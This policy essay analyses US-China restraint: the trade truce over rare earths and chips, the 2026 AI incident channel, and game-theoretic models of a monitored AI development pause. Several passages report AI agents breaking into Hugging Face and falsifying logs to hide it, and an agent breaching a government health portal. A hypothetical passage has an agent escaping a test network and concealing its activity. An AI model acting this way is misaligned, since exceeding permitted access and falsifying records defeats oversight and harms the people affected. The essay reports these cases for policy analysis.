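Washington and Beijing agreed to restraint in their trade war much faster than in any military field. On 9 October 2025 China announced export controls that could have stopped factories around the world. Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend those controls and several American measures. The two sides still did not trust each other. Within days Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury Secretary, said that the Chinese had at times "proved to be unreliable partners", according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

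### What each country needs from the other

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for products such as cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A new mine elsewhere therefore does little to reduce dependence on China unless someone also builds a refinery outside China. China's share of some other minerals is even higher. For example, it produces 99% of the primary supply of gallium, a metal used in semiconductors.

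Chinese AI developers want advanced chips, which American companies such as Nvidia design. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of chips above certain performance thresholds and of the tools for making them. It has also added many Chinese companies to its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy. In April 2025 it temporarily blocked even the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts.

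Washington worries that advanced chips could help China's military and weaken America's lead in AI. Beijing thinks Washington is mainly concerned about the lead. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "abusing export controls to suppress and contain China", according to Business Recorder's *China slams US ‘bullying’ over new warnings on Huawei chips*. The Cairo Review essay, which is highly critical of the controls, argues that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Even if that is true, the military might later use their models. But American officials speak openly about staying ahead, so Beijing's suspicion seems fairly reasonable.

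China's controls on rare earths hurt sooner than American controls on chips, though the American ones may do more damage over several years. A car factory soon stops without rare-earth magnets, while an AI developer without new chips falls behind gradually and can look for other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips (NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*).

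### The escalation of 2025

China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The licences took 45 days, so shipments paused, according to the Associated Press report *Deal with Beijing Will Speed China’s Export of Minerals to the US* (The Japan News, 2025). American tariffs on some Chinese goods rose to 145%.

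In May negotiators in Geneva agreed to postpone most of the tariffs, and Beijing promised to remove the measures it had taken since 2 April. Rare earths still arrived more slowly than Washington expected, so it blocked exports of chip design software and aircraft, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US-China deal speeds up rare earth exports from China*. The two sides repaired the deal in London in June, but China kept its licensing system, which it could speed up or slow down at will. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center said the permits would be "gone with wind" if something went wrong, such as an American arms sale to Taiwan.

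That September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A listed company could no longer get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. China's controls of 9 October reached even further. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export certain goods made outside China, including chip components, if the goods contained even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. American chip controls already applied to goods made in other countries, a method that Beijing had long condemned and was now adopting.

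Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then admitted in a television interview that it was "not sustainable" (NZ Herald's *China and US agree to fresh trade talks*).

### The terms of the truce

The table shows the main measures that the two governments suspended after Busan and what happened when the first terms ran out.

| Measure | First suspension ended | New end date |
| --- | --- | --- |
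| China's controls of 9 October 2025 on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24% tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| The American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
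| American measures against Chinese shipping | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Higher American "reciprocal" tariffs | 10 November 2026 | None, because the US Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026 |

The United States also cut a fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10%. China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028.

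Both governments kept their older controls. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that China's licensing rules from April 2025 remained in force, as did its ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces. The United States kept its main chip controls.

The two sides described the deal differently from the start. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and issue general licences, which would amount to removing every control imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry said only that it would freeze the October measures for a year while it studied and refined its plans (eNCA's *China says suspends some rare earths-related curbs for 1 year*). Much of the later dispute over compliance comes from this difference.

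### Three summits and a two-month renewal

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. After the Beijing summit, the White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's own summary did not mention rare earths. According to *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, licences were reaching carmakers and electronics companies, but companies whose products might have military uses still faced delays. Aircraft engine makers lacked yttrium for heat-resistant coatings. In the fourteen months after China put indium on its control list in February 2025, its exports of the metal fell by about two-thirds worldwide and by 77% to the United States.

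In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months. Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said China could live with the short extension because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese magnets in two months and would have to come back and ask for more. The summit also produced a plan for each side to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, but Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) reports that the two sides made no progress on rare earths and that the United States refused to bargain over chip controls.

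The truce's hardest test came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when Washington announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters would also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials saw a high risk of smuggling (CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*). The rules threatened Chinese developers' access to the rented chips they had come to rely on.

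Beijing called the rule economic coercion and said it violated the two leaders' understandings. NDTV Profit describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would add no new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals. The American list of commitments from Busan contains no such promise. Each government could therefore believe that only it was keeping the bargain.

China threatened countermeasures but did not reimpose its controls. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension of its gallium ban on 24 November, eight days after the American announcement. The next day Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which might rise to 40% if talks failed. The 20% rate stayed within the truce, which had capped Trump's second-term tariffs at about that level. Neither rate was yet in force.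 Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) notes that the public hearing would begin only on 25 January, after the truce was due to expire.

### Why both governments held back

Their dependence on each other's trade gave both governments an immediate reason to stop. In June 2025, with supply chains already disrupted, China issued temporary licences to suppliers of the three largest American carmakers. Bessent later said that the tariffs of that spring had amounted to a trade embargo. The Trump administration also wanted to avoid an economic shock before the midterm elections of November 2026, and Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in October 2027, according to Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group (The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026)).

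Each side can also check whether the other is complying, because governments publish their suspensions, customs offices count shipments, and companies complain when a licence doesn't arrive. If one side stops complying, the other can respond quickly. China can slow its permits, and the United States can bring back the Affiliates Rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). American tariffs have taken longer to impose since the Supreme Court's ruling, because the law that Trump now uses requires an investigation first.

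In the repeated game, such a short lag makes restraint very easy to sustain. If a government needs two months to notice a breach and respond, restraint holds under the first set of payoffs as long as the other side values next year's gains at least 2% as much as this year's.

But the game has only two moves, while real governments can also cheat a little. If China delivered 80% of the magnets it had promised, restarting the trade war would hurt the United States more than the shortfall did, so Washington would probably complain and keep the truce. This is roughly what has happened. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in October 2026 that rare earths were arriving, but not at the agreed volume and pace. Beijing similarly put up with the new chip rule. Fear of another trade war seems to prevent a complete breakdown better than it prevents small breaches.

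The reasons for late shipments are also unclear. Greer said that parts of the Chinese government seemed engaged while others were "quite bureaucratic" (The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*). An industry source told Reuters in 2025 that China was checking buyers carefully to keep the minerals away from the American military. As in the disputes that Lieberthal and Wang studied, American negotiators can't easily tell whether the delays come from slow officials, a military ban that the truce left in place, or deliberate pressure.

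### How long the dependence will last

Both governments are using the truce to become less vulnerable to each other. Bessent said in November 2026 that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple". A year earlier he had told the Financial Times that China's leverage would last 12 to 24 months at most, because the United States would find other suppliers (Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*). Twelve months was clearly too optimistic, since American officials were still asking for shipments a year later. Trump then said the country would have everything it needed in ten months. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) predicted that new supplies would take years.

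China is trying to replace American chips. When Washington announced the rule on rented computing, shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9% as investors bet on more demand for domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that the controls gave Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Huang has an interest in calling the controls a failure because he wants to sell chips to China, but investors also expected American restrictions to help Chinese chipmakers.

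If the United States can make its own rare earth magnets and China its own chips, a trade war will hurt each of them less and they will have less reason to avoid one. The danger may come earlier, if one country succeeds first. If the United States had its own magnets, it could tighten chip controls without fearing that its factories would run short of them. Chinese leaders who expected this might want to use their advantage in rare earths while they still had it.

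Beijing also has a reason to hold off on using its rare earth controls, because using them makes other countries look for new suppliers sooner. Bessent said China had made "a real mistake" in October 2025 by alerting everyone to the danger. The threat to withhold rare earths will probably stay effective longest if Beijing seldom carries it out.

### Whether the bargain could extend to weapons

The truce resembles the pledges that Gompert and Saunders proposed, because each country set aside a means of harming the other without giving it up. It is good evidence that such a promise can work amid distrust. But each government learned from several months of a trade war how badly the other could hurt it, and the two countries can't safely learn that from a nuclear exchange.

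The dispute also left time to negotiate. Three weeks separated China's October announcement from the Busan meeting, and most of the new controls had not yet taken effect. Xiao warns that if an AI system damaged a power grid, governments might have very little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack. Some harm is also harder to undo than a trade delay. A late shipment of magnets can still arrive the following month, but the destruction of a satellite is permanent, and a hidden breach of a weapons agreement may become visible only after it has given one side a lasting advantage.

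Some military measures are as easy to see and reverse as a trade licence. Either country could announce its missile launches in advance for two months at a time, and stop announcing them if the other did. But losing those notices would do little immediate harm, so threatening to withhold them would give neither side much leverage. Rare earths are unusual because China can cause serious damage within weeks by cutting off the supply, and can then restore it.

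## The AI talks and the incident channel, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. A government gives up no useful capability by sending a warning, and both countries would suffer if one mistook the other's accident for an attack. Even so, the agreement came almost three years after the two governments started talking about the dangers of AI, and their first official round of talks went badly.

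### From Woodside to Geneva

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The presidents authorised talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to American export controls.

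Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, gives a similar account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that Washington sent technical experts to explain the shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips.

Sun Chenghao of CISS describes the same meeting much more warmly. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he writes that the officials discussed AI risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", and he calls the talks a cautious but meaningful step. He doesn't mention a quarrel over chips, though "issues of mutual concern" could include one.

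Both accounts could be accurate, because the two delegations had different aims. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing treated the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations with Washington, like earlier talks on climate. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the technology ministries only supported it. Export controls were an obvious topic for diplomats responsible for the whole relationship, because the controls were damaging it so much.

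The controls also made American motives look suspect. Sullivan's remark that Beijing sees a trap in American proposals for limits applies well to the Geneva talks. The Americans were warning China about the most advanced AI models while blocking the chips needed to build them. A Chinese official could easily conclude that both policies were meant to keep China behind.

American participants disagree about whether the Chinese officials really found the dangers abstract. Sullivan believes they did, because Chinese companies focused on using AI in industry rather than on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts it. He thinks that China's technologists understood the risks well and that China trailed because it lacked computing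 power. If Remler is right, the Chinese officials' complaints about chips were sincere, but their indifference to safety was partly a bargaining position.

The Geneva talks had no second round. The Biden administration secured the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, but the channel did not continue under the next president, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. The State Department post that had helped lead it also disappeared.

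### What revived the talks

Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel like those it had with China in other fields but had not decided what form it should take.

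In Beijing the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week (The Standard). Bessent wanted to use the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected meetings within four to eight weeks. By July the talks had slipped to September, and Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send. Quartz (2026) reported that China now wanted technical rather than political discussions, as the Americans had in Geneva.

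That summer, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, began to cause the kind of incident that officials had only discussed. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Xiao says that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

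Fear probably revived the talks, at least on the American side. The trade truce had been in force for months without reviving them, but the administration's attitude changed within weeks of the alarm over Mythos. Better relations surely helped, because leaders who plan to meet several times a year need something to announce. But better relations cannot explain why Washington chose AI. Almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on that subject, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

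Fear explains less of Beijing's interest in talks than of Washington's. McGuire writes that the Chinese government had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, and both governments had promised in Busan to cooperate on AI before Mythos appeared. The break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain the dialogue or the idea of a channel, which the White House already wanted in May. But it may have influenced the channel's purpose. In May Bessent spoke about keeping models away from non-state actors, and by September he was asking for warnings about incidents.

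The two governments were also afraid of somewhat different things. Americans worried that China or criminals would obtain a model like Mythos, while China had reason to worry about the Americans who already had one. Remler says the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", which sounds more like fear of losing the race than of an accident. China's national vulnerability database had also reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. The two governments' main shared fear was that an AI system might do serious damage that nobody had ordered.

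### The agreement of September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that their governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the proposal excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

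Washington had excluded the subject that dominated the Geneva talks, but Beijing still agreed within a week. China may have seen that it would gain more from the warnings than the United States would. American companies had the most capable agents, and the agents that escaped that summer were American, so China could expect to receive more warnings than it sent. It could also keep complaining about chips in the trade talks, which the same officials were running. According to Xinhua, Xi said at the White House that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

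The White House published the American text late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
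| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

These texts are much closer than the two accounts of the trade truce, but they differ on terminology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "AI". Trump prefers his term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Other people use "superintelligence" for systems far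 more capable than any human. Although nobody in Washington seems to intend it, an official looking for an excuse could therefore argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

More importantly, neither text defines an incident or says how quickly a government must report one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and public statements still hadn't settled either point when the Shenzhen summit began. They also didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

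Even a well-designed incident channel would be a confidence-building measure rather than a form of restraint, because it would not require either government to stop developing or using anything.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for that month's summit, saying it would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

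Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The full Chinese account, published by Xinhua, does not mention the incident channel. Washington had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting, so the American version comes mostly from interviews.

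Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*). He also told Fox News that the two would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

Bessent gave the most specific account. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, and the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement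 from the summit contains either version. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same sentence.

On the public evidence, the two governments had kept their promise of a November exchange only in a minimal sense. The presidents discussed AI, and The Korea Times had assumed in September that the promise referred to their meeting. But the officials UDN lists as attending dealt mainly with trade, finance and foreign policy, and the reports from Shenzhen describe no separate session for AI specialists, no comparison of testing methods and no working channel. Officials may have met or opened a line without announcing it, but the governments had not yet shown publicly that they could deliver a warning.

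### If an AI agent shut down a hospital

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests the channel would probably deal with accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. For example, an American company might be testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test network and causes a hospital in Chengdu to lose its patient records and turn ambulances away.

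The hospital might well notice the attack before the company did, especially if the agent tried to hide its activity, as the agents at Hugging Face had. If the company took a week to find out, Chinese officials would have that week to settle on their own explanation.

Once the company knew, it would have to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a company might not report an incident until its lawyers had worked out whom the hospital could sue. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and researchers understand the most advanced AI best but only governments can manage an international crisis.

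American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Experts and officials have suggested thresholds that would produce quite different results.

| Threshold for a warning | In the hospital case | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent enters a network in the other country without permission (Triolo) | Washington sends a warning as soon as it learns that the agent got in | Officials might have to report many harmless intrusions |
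| An accident causes serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Washington sends a warning once the hospital can't treat patients | The warning comes too late to prevent the damage |
| The incident counts as a national security event (the American proposal) | Washington may decide that one hospital doesn't qualify | The government with something to hide makes the decision |

Triolo's threshold would make the channel most useful, because a warning on the first day might save the hospital's records. It would also require the most openness, and neither government has publicly accepted it.

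The warning also has to reach someone who can use it. Triolo suggests technical staff at an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator as the contact, and Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. In the hospital example, an engineer in Beijing could pass on instructions for shutting the agent out but couldn't call off retaliation, while a senior diplomat might do the reverse. The two governments would probably need both kinds of contact, with staff on duty at night.

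Even then, Chinese officials might not believe the warning, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing puts the chance of an accident at 30% before the warning arrives. It expects Washington to send an apologetic warning after 80% of real accidents, but also after 40% of deliberate attacks. The warning then raises Beijing's estimate to only 46%, so it still thinks a deliberate attack is more likely. American officials would be just as doubtful if the agent were Chinese and the hospital were in Ohio, since they already believe that Chinese hackers have spent years inside American infrastructure networks.

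A more convincing warning would contain something that an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the means to restore the hospital's files or records of what the agent did. If Beijing thought that a deliberate attacker would send this only 5% of the time, and an honest government 80% of the time, its estimate would rise to 87%. This applies Kydd's argument about costly signals to an accident. But the agent's records might reveal how the model works, or a software flaw that American intelligence would rather keep secret. Triolo thinks that the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information. The agents at Hugging Face falsified their records, so even an honest American government could pass on a false account.

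An early warning would also be unusually believable, because an attacker has little reason to warn the hospital before anyone there notices a problem. But a government may prefer to say nothing if it expects nobody to trace the accident. Each side will probably be most willing to report what the other would soon discover anyway, as China does with its missile tests. Such reports could still prevent a mistaken retaliation.

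### Narrow talks or wider cooperation

McGuire supports a dialogue limited to AI safety, combined with "maximum pressure" outside it. Before the Beijing summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. He argued that China believed it could catch up, and that as long as it did, it would use safety talks to seek American technology and refuse any limit that slowed it down. He would close the gaps in the export controls because he thinks this could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, Chinese leaders might then fear American models enough to want limits on both sides, and would comply because those models could detect cheating.

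He rejects the two alternatives he sees. The first is for Washington to loosen the controls and trust China to behave well once it has caught up. The second is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened the superpowers into agreeing on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. He notes that China has never been through such a crisis with the United States.

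McGuire's reading of Geneva is plausible, and American policy in the autumn of 2026 resembled his advice. Washington kept export controls out of the AI talks and then tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But his theory doesn't easily explain why the stronger country would accept limits. An America two years ahead would have much less to gain from restraint, and Bessent already describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire also says nobody could verify an AI agreement with China now, so his argument depends on future American models being able to verify one.

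The Cold War only partly supports his view. The Soviet Union was far behind in nuclear weapons when it accepted the hotline and the test ban, but it agreed to limit its missiles only in 1972, after it had largely caught up. A wide gap may therefore allow measures like the incident channel while making limits harder to agree on. That would fit China's refusal to discuss a cap on its warheads.

Xiao wants the talks to cover more subjects. She would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggests the two governments list types of infrastructure to protect and AI-assisted cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. A joint technical group could compare ways of testing models and classifying incidents. She also thinks the two countries could cooperate on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes. Sun would go further and include climate forecasting and public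 health. He hopes the two countries will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" and not only as competitors.

Some of these subjects are attractive because neither side has to give up much. But agreement on child safety would not show whether either government would admit that one of its companies had shut down a hospital. A broad agenda could also turn the talks back into the general effort to improve relations that disappointed the Americans in Geneva.

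American supporters of cooperation mostly ask for less than Xiao and Sun do. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. McGuire has a similar view of the talks themselves. After the September summit, he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the dangers.

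Xiao and McGuire disagree more sharply about what Washington should do outside the talks. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, while McGuire wants more of them. In November Beijing objected strongly to the new chip rule, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI with him, so new restrictions do not necessarily stop the talks. The rule may have made the discussion less productive, though the lack of detail from Shenzhen could equally reflect how little the two governments had prepared.

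Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. Weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down, and then wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi said that humans must always keep control of AI, but did not call for a slower pace. Neither government has published details of the "minimal" limits Trump mentioned after Shenzhen. Bessent said that competition for the lead in AI would continue.

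## Proposals for verified limits on advanced AI

An incident channel would not slow AI development in either country. Some researchers want Washington and Beijing to pause it, because they fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, both countries could gain from a pause. But each would gain more if only the other paused, and neither could easily tell whether the other was still training new models in secret. RAND, an American research organisation, models the race as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of developing advanced AI first and the perceived risks.

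*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that lawmakers in both the United States and China already appeared to be backing away from stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind the other.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, once AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power and let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked in November 2026 what it would take for such a pause to hold.

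### A pause as a game

Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In a pause, both would stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader proposes how closely they should monitor each other. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. When monitoring exposes a secret programme in time, the other country can resume advancing its own AI.

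In the payoffs below, which exclude the cost of monitoring, each country is assumed to value survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the two split equally unless one wins outright. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and advancing lowers it by 0.8. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

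| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. Monitoring helps because a country that cheats gets 3.2 only if it isn't detected in time. If it is, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets 1.0, the payoff from an open race. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so pausing is at least as good once q reaches 32%.

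That figure is surprisingly low, but it is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A country that wanted to be fairly sure of stopping a secret programme would need much more monitoring.

Monitoring also doesn't rule out a race. If both governments accept monitoring but each expects the other to cheat, both will race. A government that pauses has a 32% chance of detecting the cheating in time and getting a payoff of 1.0, and otherwise gets 0.6, for an average of about 0.73. Racing guarantees 1.0, so neither government can do better by pausing alone.

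Monitoring has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other. With the same payoffs and a 32% chance of detection, a government should pause only if it is certain that the other will. If the chance of detection is 40%, it should pause if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do so.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In the table, a government that discovers cheating prefers a race (1.0) to waiting (0.6). But in another scenario Gan considers, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting, so the follower could cheat without fear of setting off a race. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough. A more harmful rivalry always made restraint easier in the simple repeated game,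 but an AI race could be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to resume it.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan measures the follower's response window as the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. At first, catching up would take twelve months, although the follower is only six months behind. This is because the follower owes 81% of its progress in Gan's scenario to ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from a leader that has stopped.

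The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause would therefore have four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, even though the gap between the two countries' best models would look the same.

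| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring | Would both take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

If monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposing it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be about 0.383 divided by w. In month 12 of the pause, the window w is 8.61 months, so m must be 0.0445. Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27 times m, or 1.20, which lowers the value of staying in the pause from 2.5 to 1.30. Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries stay in. A year later the window is 5.74 months and the loss from sufficient monitoring is 1.80. Staying in is then worth 0.70, so both would rather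 race. The two options are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

A fixed inspection standard can fail for the same reason. If inspectors took ten months to find a secret programme, the leader could respond in time at the start of the pause but not at month 12, because the follower would already have overtaken it.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8 of a planned three-year pause, but if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower also promised to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could confirm it, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

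Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This somewhat supports McGuire's view that a wider American lead would make limits easier to enforce. But if the leader could expect to get 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement could last only 2.9 months. A bigger lead might therefore make Beijing less willing to sign, even as it gave Washington more time to respond.

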